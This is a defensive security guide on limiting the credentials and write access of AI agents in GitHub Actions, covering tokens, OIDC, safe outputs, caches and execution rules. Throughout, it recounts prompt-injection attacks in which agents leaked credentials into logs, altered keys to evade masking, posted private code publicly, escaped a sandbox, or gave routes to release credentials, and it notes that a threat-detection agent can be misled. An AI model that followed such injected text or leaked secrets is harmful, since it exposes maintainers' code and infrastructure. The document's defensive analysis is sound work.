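Being strict about one of these doesn't make up for being lax about another. For example, an agent whose token can't change anything may still copy a private file into a public log.

### Comparing the credentials

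| Credential | Operations | Where it works | How long it works | Acts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow token | Set in the workflow file | The workflow's own repository | Until the job ends, or six hours at most on GitHub's machines | github-actions[bot] |
| Installation token | The App's permissions, or fewer on request | Repositories that have the App, or fewer on request | One hour | The App's bot account |
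| Fine-grained personal access token | Chosen individually | Repositories its owner selects | Until it expires or someone revokes it | Its owner |
| Classic personal access token | Broad scopes | Every repository its owner can reach | Until it expires or someone revokes it | Its owner |
| Cloud credentials obtained with an OIDC token | Set by the cloud role | The cloud account | Set by the provider, often an hour | The cloud role |

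The workflow token is usually the best starting point, because a reviewer can read its permissions in the workflow file and the token can't change any other repository. Once a workflow lists some permissions, GitHub withholds nearly all the others. In September 2026, GitHub added a read-only permission for Dependabot's alerts, so an agent can now use the workflow token to summarise vulnerable packages.

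Personal access tokens are a poor choice for an agent, even when their permissions are narrow. The agent acts as the token's owner, so if a maintainer supplied the token, the agent's comments appear under the maintainer's name. Another agent's gate would accept those comments, and integrity filtering would rank them as approved. Classic tokens also tend to give access to too many repositories. The CodeBreach token, for example, gave admin rights over several.

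GitHub has removed two reasons for using a broader token than the workflow token. Its Copilot command-line agent can now run on the workflow token, so projects don't have to store a personal token for it. Pull requests opened with the workflow token previously didn't start the project's tests, but since June 2026 they can once a user approves, according to RSS Parrot's *actions Archives*, which republishes GitHub's announcements.

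A credential that lasts for months gives a thief more time to use it, and maintainers have to remember to revoke it. Trent (2026), in *Hardening GitHub Actions and CI/CD Against 2026 Supply-Chain Attacks*, describes an attack on Trivy, Aqua Security's vulnerability scanner. In February 2026, attackers stole a powerful service-account token from one of Trivy's workflows. Aqua replaced its credentials, but not completely, and on 19 March the attackers pointed most version tags of two Trivy actions at malicious code. Projects that referred to those tags executed the code in their next pipeline run.

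A similar attack hit Ultralytics, a computer-vision library, in December 2024. According to Houwing, the attackers published two of their four malicious releases with a PyPI token that nobody had revoked.

GitHub now advises projects to remove long-lived credentials from their pipelines before anything else. An agent's model key is often hard to remove, so Microsoft recommends a separate key for each workflow and environment. It also suggests alerts for traffic spikes, new IP addresses, and calls to parts of the service that the workflow has never used.

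Short-lived tokens help less during the run, since a program can misuse a token within seconds. A token's permissions therefore matter even if the token expires with the job.

### How a read-only job could reach write access

The Claude action can use two GitHub credentials, and the permissions in the workflow file limit only one of them. RyotaK quotes the standard workflow that Anthropic's setup creates, which gives its job these permissions:

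```
contents: read
pull-requests: read
issues: read
actions: read
id-token: write
```

A reviewer could easily take this for a read-only job. The last line doesn't let the job change anything in the repository. It lets the job ask GitHub for an OIDC token, which the action then uses as follows:

1. The action requests an OIDC token from GitHub.
2. GitHub returns a signed statement of which workflow is running in which repository.
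3. The action sends the statement to Anthropic's server.
4. The server verifies it and returns an installation token for the Claude GitHub App.

The installation token has the permissions that an administrator accepted when installing the App. In the version RyotaK examined, these included write access to code, issues, pull requests and workflow files. The workflow's `permissions` block doesn't reduce them, because it applies only to the workflow token.

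An agent that fixes bugs has to push code, and the exchange lets it do so without the project storing a permanent key. The fault was that the agent could read the credentials its job used to request OIDC tokens. An outsider who tricked the agent into revealing them could repeat the exchange and get an installation token too. The maintainers' restrictions on the agent's tools wouldn't limit the outsider, who could use the token without the agent.

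Anthropic's later fixes make these credentials harder for an agent to reach. Maintainers can avoid the exchange by giving the action the workflow token and removing `id-token: write`. The permissions block then shows everything the agent's GitHub token can do. If the agent needs the App, the service that issues the token can request fewer permissions for it, which GitHub allows for each installation token.

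### Trusting a workflow instead of an actor

Cloud providers, like Anthropic's server, have to decide which OIDC tokens to accept. Each token contains claims, which are GitHub-signed facts about the run. In January 2023, GitHub added claims for the workflow file and its commit, and for the numeric IDs of the repository, its owner and the actor. A company can set conditions on these claims that a run must meet before it can use a cloud role.

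| Condition | Example | What it keeps out |
|---|---|---|
| Repository ID | `456789` | Other repositories, including a new one with the same name |
| Branch | `refs/heads/main` | Runs on other branches |
| Workflow file | `deploy.yml` on the main branch | Other workflows in the repository |
| Environment | `production` | Jobs that don't use that environment |
| Actor ID | `111222` | Runs that other accounts caused |

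The actor ID is permanent and genuine, but it is the least useful of these conditions because a workflow's need for cloud access depends on its task, not on who starts it. A deployment workflow needs that access whichever maintainer starts it, while an issue sorter doesn't need it even if the project's founder does. Checking the actor ID also has the same problems as checking github.actor, since an outsider may be able to make a trusted bot the actor.

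A condition on the branch can also fail to distinguish the sorter from the deployment workflow. Workflows triggered by a new issue run on the default branch, so both OIDC tokens contain the same branch. If the cloud rule trusts every run on main and the sorter has `id-token: write`, a misled sorter could obtain the deployment role. Adding the workflow file to the rule's conditions prevents this.

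Some providers' rules check only the subject claim, which by default combines the repository with a branch or an environment. GitHub lets administrators change what the subject contains, for example by adding the workflow file (GitHub, 2022).

Large organisations may not want to maintain a rule for every repository. GitHub's *Actions OIDC tokens now support repository custom properties* (2026) announced a feature that lets administrators attach a property to a group of repositories and write one cloud access rule based on it. However, anyone who can change a repository's property can give that repository access.

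Older rules may still identify a repository by name alone. Microsoft recommends moving existing rules in Entra, its identity service, to the format with permanent IDs, according to the British Ministry of Justice's guidance *OIDC immutable subjects*.

All these conditions identify a job but don't distinguish between the programs that run in it. In the Claude case, an outsider who repeated the exchange with the job's credentials would have received an OIDC token with the correct repository, branch and workflow file. A job that runs an agent on text from strangers is therefore safer without `id-token: write`, however precise the cloud's rules are.

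### GitHub's planned scoped secrets

Stored secrets are harder to tie to a particular workflow. According to GitHub's *Secrets*, a project can keep them at the organisation, repository or environment level. An agent that sorts issues won't receive a publishing key unless its workflow file names the key. But someone who can push a new workflow file to any branch can use the project's repository secrets in it, because a push runs the workflow from the pushed commit.

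*The wfx CI secret stealer* (Aukia, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026, someone began using thousands of stolen GitHub credentials to plant a program that steals pipeline secrets. A misled agent could plant such a program too if its installation token can write workflow files, even if the main branch is protected.

In March 2026, GitHub announced a remedy called scoped secrets. Maintainers will be able to bind a secret to a branch, an environment, a workflow file or a trusted reusable workflow (one that other workflows can call). GitHub won't give the secret to a modified or unexpected workflow. Workflows will also stop automatically passing secrets to the reusable workflows they call. Separately, write access to a repository will no longer include managing its secrets.

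GitHub aimed to release a public preview of scoped secrets within three to six months and the full version at about six months, around September 2026. Scoped secrets were not among the improvements GitHub listed in July, and its Actions announcements up to 30 November do not include their release. GitHub has released other parts of the same plan, including the full version of lockfiles on 28 October, which fix the exact version of every action a workflow uses (GitHub, 2026).

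For now, the closest substitute is an environment secret. A project can restrict an environment to certain branches, so workflows on other branches can't obtain that environment's secrets. GitHub (2021) also describes keeping secrets in an outside store, such as HashiCorp's Vault or Azure Key Vault, and having the workflow fetch them during the run. This makes replacing secrets easier, but the workflow still needs a way to log in to the store.

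Scoped secrets will do less to protect the agent's own key. An issue sorter needs its model key, so the sorter's job would still receive that key even if it were correctly scoped, and a stranger's text might trick the agent into revealing it. Scoped secrets mainly protect the project's other keys from workflows that don't need them.

### Credentials left in files by earlier steps

All the steps in a job share one machine, so an agent may be able to read credentials that the maintainers never meant to give it. Wiz lists several common actions that leave credentials on disk for later steps to use:

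| Earlier step | What it may leave |
|---|---|
| `google-github-actions/auth` | Google Cloud service account credentials |
| `aws-actions/configure-aws-credentials` | AWS access keys |
| `azure/login` | Credentials for a program's Azure account |
| `docker/login-action` | Logins for container registries |
| `actions/checkout` with a deploy key | An SSH private key |

These credentials can be more valuable than a model key, because they often give access to a company's infrastructure. They also don't look like secrets to the model. Wiz found that the default models of the main agent actions were very cautious with secrets from GitHub's own store, but less cautious with files that a login step had created.

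In Wiz's test, a Gemini issue sorter reached its model through Google Cloud, so it needed a login step. Wiz opened an issue that appeared to ask for routine information about the repository. The agent refused to put the result in a new issue, but it printed the credential file's contents in the run's log. On a public repository, anyone with a GitHub account can read that log.

Detailed logging adds to the risk. The Claude action's `show_full_output` setting publishes the result of every step the agent takes. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised the secrets in the file only after reading it, when the log had already recorded the contents. Wiz advises against using this setting or its Gemini equivalent, `gemini_debug`, in public repositories.

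GitHub hides the values of stored secrets in logs, but this is easy to defeat. Houwing recounts a 2021 warning from GitHub Security Lab that code in a workflow can print a secret in another form. A misled agent can do the same. When Microsoft tested the Claude action, Microsoft's prompt got the agent to alter the model key slightly before printing it, and GitHub's scanner missed the altered key.

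On 9 November 2026, GitHub (2026) began a public preview of a feature that scans logs for known kinds of secret and alerts the maintainers. This helps them find a leak and revoke the key, but it can't prevent the leak because the scan starts only after the run ends. The scan looks for the usual patterns of each provider's keys, so it would probably miss an altered key.

The better fix is to keep the agent and the login step apart. Wiz advises against combining a login action and an agent with wide access in the same workflow. At a minimum, the login belongs in a separate job, because each job on a GitHub-hosted runner starts on a fresh machine. A company's own runners may keep files from one job to the next, so they also need cleaning between jobs.

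If the agent needs the cloud login to reach its model, the maintainers can't separate the login from the agent. They can instead create a cloud role that can only call the model, so someone with a leaked credential can run up charges but can't reach the company's data.

GitHub's checkout component also stores the workflow token on disk by default so that later Git commands can use it. Setting `persist-credentials` to `false` turns this off. Many workflows save their results as artifacts that other people can download, and these can include files containing tokens. Houwing notes that Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, found tokens in the artifacts of projects owned by Google, Microsoft and AWS.

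### GitLost and the risk of read access

Permission to read seems much safer than permission to push code, but its risk depends on who can see the agent's replies. In July 2026, Levi, in *GitLost*, described an agent built with GitHub Agentic Workflows that could leak private code, although it could write nothing except comments. Levi works for the security company Noma. The workflow had four relevant settings:

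- It started when somebody assigned an issue.
- The agent read the issue's title and body.
- It could reply with a public comment.
- It could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

Levi opened an issue in a public repository that looked like an ordinary request from a sales executive. An automation assigned the issue, and the agent posted the contents of a file from a private repository in a public comment. GitHub had safeguards against this, but a small change in wording got past them. The demonstration used Noma's own test repositories.

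The trigger gave less protection than it seemed to, because the automation assigned the issue without anyone judging its contents. In practice, a stranger could start the agent, even though assigning an issue requires at least the triage role. A reviewer might take that requirement to mean that a trusted person looks at each issue before the agent does.

A workflow token can't read other private repositories, so somebody must also have chosen to give the workflow a broader credential. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) reports that Noma recommends giving agents only the access they need and limiting what they can disclose in public. It also quotes the technology executive Vijendra Malhotra, who advises treating everything such an agent can read as "one well-crafted issue away from public".

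Either restriction would have stopped the leak. An agent that answers the public can work with access to only its own repository, and one that searches private code can post its answers in a private repository. Projects that need both functions can use two agents with separate credentials, as long as the private agent's output doesn't reach the public one.

The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reports that the flaw has no code fix and that GitHub had not documented it. There is no fix in the sense that nobody can reliably stop a model from following a stranger's text, but GitHub could block the leak by enforcing the secrecy rule in its design for integrity filtering, which it doesn't yet enforce. Agentic Workflows became generally available on 28 October 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*), so more projects now have to make this restriction themselves.

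The security company Invariant Labs had already shown a similar leak through GitHub's connector for AI assistants in May 2025 (BeyondMachines, 2025). In that case, the agent worked for an individual developer and used that person's access. The advice was much the same, namely to give the assistant access only to the repositories it needs.

### When one workflow can edit what another reads

In GitLost, a single agent had too much access. RyotaK found that two workflows with more limited exposure could also create a serious problem together. Anyone could start the first, Anthropic's example issue sorter, and its token could write to issues but not to code. The second was the standard Claude workflow, which could obtain the App's installation token but which only people with write access could start.

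The sorter's token could edit a maintainer's issue, which the second workflow would then trust. An outsider who gained control of that token could therefore influence the second agent and, through it, take over the repository's code. A reviewer who looked at each workflow separately might have approved both, because the only one open to outsiders had little power.

The second gate was flawed because it checked only who had started the run, even though someone else could have written the current text. Anthropic's time cutoff fixed this for edits made after the trigger, and turning off the public run summary removed one way the sorter's token could leak.

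The workflow token normally expires with its job, so an outsider would have had little time to use a stolen copy. The short lifetime makes the escalation harder than RyotaK's outline suggests, but it isn't a complete defence. In Anthropic's claude-code repository, the sorting agent also had a tool for updating issues, so it could have made a harmful edit without anyone stealing the token.

Anthropic's cutoff doesn't cover edits made before a maintainer calls the agent. If the sorter rewrites an old issue on Monday and a maintainer asks for a fix on Tuesday, the agent will read the altered text because it predates the request. A stricter gate would also check who last edited the issue, which GitHub records. Removing the sorter's permission to edit issues is simpler, because that one change also protects every other workflow that reads them.

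Workflows can also influence each other through the cache, which token permissions don't cover. According to Houwing, the researcher Adnan Khan demonstrated in 2024 that even a run without secrets or write permissions could put harmful files in the cache for a release workflow to load. The first two malicious Ultralytics releases were made this way. GitHub now limits what untrusted runs can write to the cache and offers a `cache-mode` setting that restricts cache access for a single workflow or job.

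When reviewing a pipeline with several agents, it helps to list everything that one workflow can write and another reads. Besides issues and the cache, this usually includes labels, branches and saved artifacts.

### Three permission sets for an issue sorter

The table shows how much the choice of credential matters for an agent that only has to label new issues. In this example, the repository is public, strangers can start the agent, and the agent needs a key for its model.

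| Permission set | Worst a misled agent could do |
|---|---|
| Workflow token with `issues: read`; a second job applies labels from a fixed list | Choose a wrong label from the list, waste the model budget, or reveal the model key if its tools can reach it |
| Workflow token with `issues: write` | All of the above, and apply any label, including the approval label; rewrite other people's issues; mislead a more powerful agent that reads those issues |
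| Installation token of the Claude App | All of the above, and push malicious code, change workflow files, and obtain the project's other secrets |

All three sets are enough for the task, so the sorter does not need the extra permissions in the second and third rows. A project might still end up with the third set by accident, because the Claude action uses the App's token unless the workflow supplies another one.

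Branch protection only partly reduces the harm in the third row. It may stop the agent from changing the main branch, but the agent could still push a new workflow to another branch and use it to access the repository's secrets. That workflow would not be able to access secrets stored in an environment that accepts only the main branch.

Moving from the third set to the second removes the threat to the code, unless another agent acts on the issues. The second set still allows more than the task needs, because GitHub has no permission for labels alone. A token that can add a label to an issue can also rewrite its text. Maintainers can restrict the agent to a labelling tool, but the agent's own software enforces that restriction, and researchers have repeatedly found ways around its limits.

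Microsoft recommends a rule of thumb, the Agents Rule of Two. A workflow may have at most two of these three things: untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to make changes or communicate externally. An issue-sorting agent with `issues: write` has all three, since it reads reports from strangers, holds a model key and can edit issues.

The first set comes closer to meeting the rule, because the agent can't directly change anything on GitHub. Safe outputs apply the same idea by having a separate job check the agent's proposals and apply them. But the sorter would still break the rule if it could fetch web pages or if the run published its full output, since either would give it a way to disclose the model key.

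## Keeping write access out of the agent's hands

Safe outputs start from the assumption that a stranger's text may mislead the agent. The agent can read the repository but can't change it. When it decides on an action, it records a proposal, such as adding the label `bug` to an issue. After the agent stops, a separate job with write access checks the proposal against limits the maintainers set in advance and applies it if it passes.

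This design depends less than any gate on who started the run. An outsider who gets past the gate can influence the agent's proposals but can't obtain a change that the limits rule out. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft, makes separating write access from the agent its first principle. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting agents to tools.) The specification requires write permissions to be in a different job from the AI, and it allows the agent's job to pass on its proposals only as a stored file.

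### Authority from the credential instead of the name

The idea is related to capability-based security. Most access control systems decide what a requester may do by checking the requester's identity. A capability is a credential that identifies a particular resource and lets anyone who holds it use that resource in a particular way, so the system doesn't need to know who the holder is.

Norm Hardy used the story of the confused compiler to argue for capabilities. In a capability system, a user who wanted debugging output written to a file would have to give the compiler a capability for that file. The user would have had no capability for the billing file, so the request would have failed. The compiler's own capability would have covered only its usage statistics.

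GitHub's *Security Architecture* treats the tokens in an agent's pipeline as "imported capabilities" that limit what each component can do to the outside world. The workflow's configuration determines which component receives which token. An agent that holds only a read-only token can't write, no matter how trusted the person who started it is.

GitHub's tokens are much coarser than the capabilities Hardy had in mind. A suitable capability would let an issue sorter add one label from a short list to one issue, but GitHub has no token that narrow. Safe outputs make up for this by giving the broad token to a small program that performs only the permitted operation.

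That program is still a deputy, because it uses its own authority to carry out the agent's requests. It is harder to confuse than Hardy's compiler because the maintainers have already decided which operations it may perform, how often and where.

### GitHub Agentic Workflows, stage by stage

In GitHub Agentic Workflows, maintainers write a file that contains settings and a task description in plain English. A compiler turns the file into a standard workflow. It rejects invalid settings, pins the workflow's actions to exact versions, and by default doesn't allow the agent's job any write permission. The model interprets the task description, so an instruction such as "never close an issue" isn't enforced the way a setting is.

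| Stage | What happens | Decided by |
|---|---|---|
| Role check | The run stops unless the actor has a permitted role | Fixed rule |
| Input cleaning | Code neutralises HTML tags, control characters and untrusted links | Fixed rule |
| Agent | A model reads the material in an isolated container and chooses what to propose | Model |
| Network | A firewall blocks traffic to domains that aren't on a list | Fixed rule |
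| Model access | A proxy passes the agent's requests to the model, so the agent doesn't need the key | Fixed rule |
| Buffered output | The agent's proposals go into a file | Fixed rule |
| Threat detection | A second AI agent passes or fails the proposals | Model, plus any scanners the maintainers add |
| Write jobs | Code checks the proposals against the limits and applies them | Fixed rule |

An issue sorter has to relax the role check to be useful, so the later stages have to work even when a stranger started the run.

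Input cleaning removes some ways of disguising text and cuts off anything beyond 0.5 megabytes or 65,000 lines. It doesn't filter by meaning, so a persuasive sentence in plain English passes unchanged. It also runs before the agent starts, so comments that the agent fetches later depend on integrity filtering.

The network list limits where a misled agent can send data, but not what it sends. Each domain the maintainers add is another place the agent could leak data to, so the compiler's strict mode rejects wildcards.

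Even with the most limited permission set for an issue sorter, the agent's tools might have been able to reach the model key. The proxy addresses this weakness. With the agents that GitHub supports, the key stays in a separate container. GitHub warns that the proxy doesn't distinguish between programs inside the agent's container. A misled agent can therefore still run up charges, but it can't reveal the key because it never receives it.

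The agent has tools with names like "create issue" and "add comment", but calling one only adds a line to the file proposing that action. The agent's own job first checks that the proposal has the right form, though a compromised agent might get around this check. The write job, which the agent can't reach, then checks quantity and content.

Threat detection relies on a model's judgement. The detection agent normally uses the same model as the first agent, with a prompt that tells it to look for leaked secrets, malicious code and breaches of policy. It has no write access, and the write jobs run only if it finishes and returns a "safe" verdict. But it also reads the original run's context, so text that misled the first agent may mislead it too, and using the same model for both makes this more likely. Maintainers can add conventional scanners, such as TruffleHog for credentials and Semgrep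 for dangerous code, which apply the same rules every time.

Each write job gets only the permissions its task needs, so the job that posts comments can't push code. According to GitHub's draft specification, the checks run in a set order:

1. The proposal has the required form.
2. The number of proposals is within the limit.
3. Code removes unsafe content from the text.
4. Links lead to permitted domains, if the maintainers have listed any.
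5. The target repository is permitted.
6. Any references to other items can be resolved.

The job contacts GitHub only after that. Whether a misled agent can do harm therefore depends mostly on how strict the maintainers' limits are.

### One issue and a misled agent

Suppose a stranger opens an issue on a public repository, reporting that a program crashes when it exports a file. Anyone may start the agent, which can read only this repository. The maintainers allow it one comment on the issue that started the run and up to two labels from `bug`, `documentation` and `question`. Normally, the agent would propose the label `bug` and a comment asking which version the reporter uses, and the write jobs would add both to the issue.

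If the stranger's text misleads the agent, the result depends on what it proposes:

| Proposal | Result |
|---|---|
| An approval label that another agent trusts | The write job refuses it, because the label isn't on the list |
| Two comments | The write job refuses both, because the limit is one |
| A comment in another repository | The write job refuses it, because the maintainers haven't listed any other repository |
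| A change to the code | The agent has no tool for this, and no job has the permission |
| A comment with a link to a malicious site | The link stays unless the maintainers have listed permitted domains or threat detection stops the run |
| The label `question` for a real crash | The write job applies it |
| A comment with false advice | The write job posts it unless threat detection stops the run |

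The link is easy to overlook because the draft specification leaves the filter for outgoing links off by default. A project that accepts issues from the public should set a list for this filter.

False advice is harder to prevent. The comment appears under a bot's name, so the reporter may take it for the project's own answer. GitHub acknowledges that an agent can produce plausible but inappropriate text while staying within its limits, and recommends monitoring and periodic review. By default, each comment ends with a note that names the workflow and links to the run, so maintainers can trace a bad one more easily. A permitted comment can also reveal anything private that the agent can read, as GitLost showed.

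The limits apply to each run separately, so a stranger who opens 50 issues can still get 50 comments. The project may also need to limit how often the workflow runs. The draft specification rejects the whole batch when the agent exceeds a limit, so one hostile issue in a nightly run that handles many issues could cause the write job to discard the results for all the others.

Maintainers can test their settings in staged mode, which shows what the write jobs would have done without changing anything.

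### The two-job labeller in the Codex repository

A project can also separate reading from writing without GitHub's framework, as the openai/codex labeller does with two jobs. In the simplified version that Wang and colleagues describe, the labelling job takes the agent's final message, extracts the label names and attaches them to the issue.

This version has no threat detection, no limit on the number of labels and no list of permitted labels. The agent is prompted to choose labels for the issue, but the labelling job attaches any existing label the agent names.

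The labelling job avoids the elementary-data mistake because it handles the agent's message only as data. But the stranger can still influence a job with more authority through it.

The agent's answer is close to harmless if the labelling job accepts only a few values and a wrong one has only minor consequences. For example, labelling a crash report as a question wastes a maintainer's time. The risk is much greater if another part of the pipeline acts on the answer. An approval label may let the stranger's text reach an agent that edits code. A file name or version number may determine what a script builds, and a written summary may become part of another agent's prompt.

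GitHub's rule against endless loops helps a little, because a label applied with the workflow token doesn't start another workflow. But the label stays on the issue, and a later run can still rely on it.

A reviewer can test a design like this by imagining that the stranger wrote the agent's answer directly, and asking what the job with write access would do with it. A labelling job should compare each complete name with a fixed list, discard any that aren't on it, and limit how many labels it applies. The same question arises in many other pipelines, since 371 of the 1,033 candidate actions that Wang and colleagues examined pass a model's output to later steps.

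### A cache shared with the release

Separating the jobs works only if the agent's job can't affect a privileged job except through the agent's answer. In several projects, the cache provided another route, because the limits on a job's token don't apply to the cache. SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target* (2026) describes a May 2026 attack on TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries, in which an ordinary pull request workflow and the release workflow used the same cache entry.

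#### Cline

At Cline, the entry point was an AI agent built on the Claude action, which the project added on 21 December 2025 to sort issues. Anyone could start the agent, and it could run shell commands. Its token could write to issues but not to code. But according to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the agent shared a cache with the nightly release workflow, which had access to the project's publishing credentials. An outsider who ran code through the agent could use the cache to reach those credentials.

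The researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, but Cline didn't act until Khan published it on 9 February. Cline removed the sorter within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. The exposed token stayed active, although npm's management page showed no active tokens. Somebody used the exposed token on 17 February to publish the unauthorised version.

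Cline found no unauthorised change to its source code, so the limits on the sorter's GitHub token appear to have worked. They didn't protect the npm token, which the release workflow used.

Cline has removed its AI sorting workflows and stopped using the cache in any workflow that handles publishing credentials. It now publishes with short-lived OIDC credentials, and when it replaces a credential, it tests that the old one no longer works. Removing the cache from the release does the most to restore the boundary between the agent and publishing access. OIDC leaves no lasting token to steal, but malicious code that reached the release job through the cache might still be able to publish while the job ran.

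Cline also concluded that giving a model shell access while it reads untrusted text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". A sorting agent rarely needs a shell, so leaving that tool out is a simple precaution.

#### Codex

The Codex labeller had a similar weakness despite its two jobs. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) describes how a prompt injection in the labeller could give an attacker control of OpenAI's official npm package for Codex, which developers download millions of times a month. The researchers, from the security company Depi, also had to escape the agent's sandbox, the restricted environment in which it runs commands. The cache then provided a route from the labeller to the release.

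The attack exploited a cache that the agent's job shared with the release. A fixed list of labels would not have prevented it, because the attack didn't depend on how the labelling job used the agent's answer. This weakness is easy to underestimate. Depi's scanner had flagged the labeller, but its customers thought the warning was a false positive.

#### Closing the route

In June 2026, GitHub restricted its cache in a way that blocks this route for runs that outsiders can start. These runs can still load cached files but can no longer save them, so projects that relied on them to save files now need a separate workflow started by a trusted event, such as a push. Worty and Madder began working together about six months before they published in November, so they may have found the Codex route before this change.

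The restriction doesn't cover scheduled runs, which can still write to the cache because outsiders can't start them. A nightly issue sorter therefore counts as trusted even though strangers wrote most of what it reads. Maintainers can close this gap with the `cache-mode` setting, reported in September in *GitHub Actions Adds cache-mode to Limit Cache Poisoning Risk* (Gooding, 2026). A release workflow that uses no cache, like Cline's, is safer still.

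Agents that keep notes between runs create the same problem on a smaller scale, since one run may save something that misleads the next. GitHub Agentic Workflows keeps a separate set of notes for each integrity level. A run that accepts only approved text can't read notes from a run that accepted anything, although the less restricted run can read notes from the stricter one. Changing the filter's settings makes the next run ignore the old notes. Runs at the same level still share notes, so one stranger's issue could affect how the agent handles another's.

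### What the separation costs

The full design makes every run slower and more expensive, because GitHub has to start several jobs and threat detection needs another call to a model. A false alarm from the detection agent also blocks legitimate work.

The agent can't see the results of its proposals either. If it proposes opening an issue and mentioning it in a comment, the issue doesn't have a number yet. GitHub has the agent use a temporary identifier, which the write job later replaces with the real number. This design is poorly suited to tasks that require the agent to make a change, look at the result and decide what to do next.

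Agents that edit code are harder to isolate because they need compilers and other tools installed on the runner. GitHub's *Under the hood* describes this as a basic trade-off between security and usefulness. As a compromise, GitHub makes most of the runner's files read-only to the agent and hides selected directories. However, the agent can write to the runner's home directory, where some login steps leave credentials, so those steps still belong in a separate job.

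The protection doesn't cover write permissions that maintainers grant directly or custom jobs they add, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026). A custom job that passes the agent's answer to a script needs the same review as the Codex labeller.

For an agent that only picks labels, two jobs and a fixed list are probably enough, provided it has no shell, can't reach its model key and can't write to the cache. Such a workflow is short enough for one person to review. An agent that comments in public or edits code needs more protection, and maintainers who build their own firewall, proxy and output checks are more likely to make mistakes than those who use GitHub's. Rojas reports that the framework is available on GitHub's free and paid plans. It can run Claude, Codex or Copilot, so a project doesn't have to change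 models to use it.

None of these checks can establish that a code change is correct. A write job can limit the agent to one pull request, and a scanner can look for known dangerous patterns, but a subtle fault may pass both, so someone still has to read the change before it is merged.

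## Enforcing rules and approvals outside the workflow file

Most of the gates described so far are conditions in a workflow file or settings of an action that the file calls. A reviewer can read them next to the job they protect, but every workflow needs its own gate, and one omission can give a stranger access. Google's adk-python, for example, had the right check in one workflow but not in three others. *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* (2026) reports that, among projects that publish on PyPI, the zizmor scanner's test for excessive permissions matched 102,235 repositories and its test for dangerous triggers matched 7,025. These figures are upper limits, because the scanner checks only the files and not the protective settings that maintainers have made elsewhere.

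The people a gate is meant to restrict may also be able to edit it. A push runs the workflow file from the pushed commit, so an attacker who has stolen an account with write access can delete the gate's condition. In September 2025, PyPI (2025) reported that attackers had changed workflows in many different repositories to send stored publishing tokens to outside servers. The attackers obtained some tokens but apparently didn't use them on PyPI, and PyPI invalidated them. A stricter condition in those workflow files would not have helped, because the attackers were rewriting the files.

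### Workflow execution protections

GitHub's remedy is to keep the rules in its settings instead of the repository's files. GitHub announced this feature, called workflow execution protections, in March 2026 and released a public preview on 18 June. It became generally available on 17 September, according to Smith (2026), in *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI*. Administrators write an allow list, and GitHub checks it before a run starts. The list can contain two kinds of rules:

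- An actor rule limits who can trigger workflows. It can name individual users, repository roles, GitHub Apps, Copilot and Dependabot.
- An event rule limits which events can start them, such as `push`, `pull_request`, `pull_request_target` or `workflow_dispatch` (a manual start).

Administrators can set the rules for a single repository, an organisation or an enterprise. GitHub's *Workflow execution protections* gives the example of allowing only maintainers to start workflows manually. The September release added rules for individual workflow files, so a team can let only a few people run its deployment workflow while every contributor can still run its tests. It also added an API, which lets a team review its policies the same way it reviews its code.

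The rules also have an evaluate mode, in which GitHub reports what a rule would have blocked but lets the run proceed. Smith notes that GitHub's documentation lists this mode as a feature of Enterprise Cloud, its plan for large companies, so a smaller organisation may have to test a new rule on an unimportant repository first.

The default check in the Claude and Codex actions is based on the assumption that anyone with write access could run whatever they liked anyway. An actor rule can make that assumption false by preventing someone with write access from running workflows. If the rule covers only the deployment workflow, that person may still be able to start an agent with equally powerful credentials, so the agent's workflow needs the same rule.

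### The default block on pull_request_target

The default block on `pull_request_target` is an event rule that GitHub wrote itself. GitHub planned to enforce it on 2 November 2026, then postponed enforcement to 2 December. Until then the rule ran in evaluate mode, apart from two-hour trials on 9 and 16 November, when affected runs failed with an error message. The rule doesn't apply to private repositories or to GitHub Enterprise Server.

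The rule stops agent reviews of outside contributions in projects that use this event to run them. An administrator could restore the reviews by allowing the event only for the review workflow's file. This is safer than allowing it for the whole repository, which would also reopen it for every other workflow there, including any added later. Adding the exception is also a good time to check what the agent's token can do, since the review will again run with the project's secrets on a stranger's material.

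### Which failures the rules would have stopped

Event rules work best against attacks that use a privileged event the project doesn't need. Trent traces the Trivy attack to a misconfigured `pull_request_target` workflow that ran an outsider's code with access to a powerful token. A rule against that event would have prevented the theft. It would also have helped Kong, which had fixed its workflow but missed some old branches. A rule in the settings applies whatever a branch's workflow file contains.

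| Failure | Event rule | Actor rule |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider makes Dependabot the actor (Spring Security, tRPC) | Stops it by leaving out `pull_request_target` | Doesn't stop it if Dependabot is on the list |
| Privileged run of a stranger's code (Trivy) | Stops it by leaving out `pull_request_target` | Stops it if only maintainers are on the list |
| Comment text inserted in a shell script (elementary-data) | Stops it by leaving out `issue_comment` | Stops it if only maintainers are on the list |
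| Outsider's App passes as a trusted bot (Claude action) | Stops it only by ending all runs started by issues | Stops it if the list names each App |
| Stranger misleads an open issue sorter (Cline) | Stops it only by switching off the sorter | Stops it only by refusing the public |
| Automation assigns a stranger's issue to an agent (GitLost) | Stops it only by ending all runs started by issues | Stops it if the automation isn't on the list |
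| Late comment enters a maintainer's run (CodeAnt's test) | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it |
| Partial match of an account ID (CodeBreach) | Doesn't apply, because AWS runs the build | Doesn't apply |

An actor rule that allows Dependabot doesn't prevent confused deputy attacks through Dependabot. GitHub says the rule controls who triggers a workflow, and in Vincent's attack the bot does trigger it. The rule would also need to check the pull request's author, which isn't among the identities or events that GitHub lists. The same problem affects any App the rule allows that outsiders can influence.

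Combining the two kinds of rules reduces the harm. If a policy allows Dependabot but not `pull_request_target`, an outsider who borrows the bot's identity on a pull request from a fork can start only an unprivileged `pull_request` run. Dependabot can still do useful work, because workflows for its own updates can also run on `pull_request`.

Most agents start from issues and comments, which GitHub's default rule doesn't cover. An organisation that relies on that rule alone leaves those agents and its `workflow_run` workflows unprotected.

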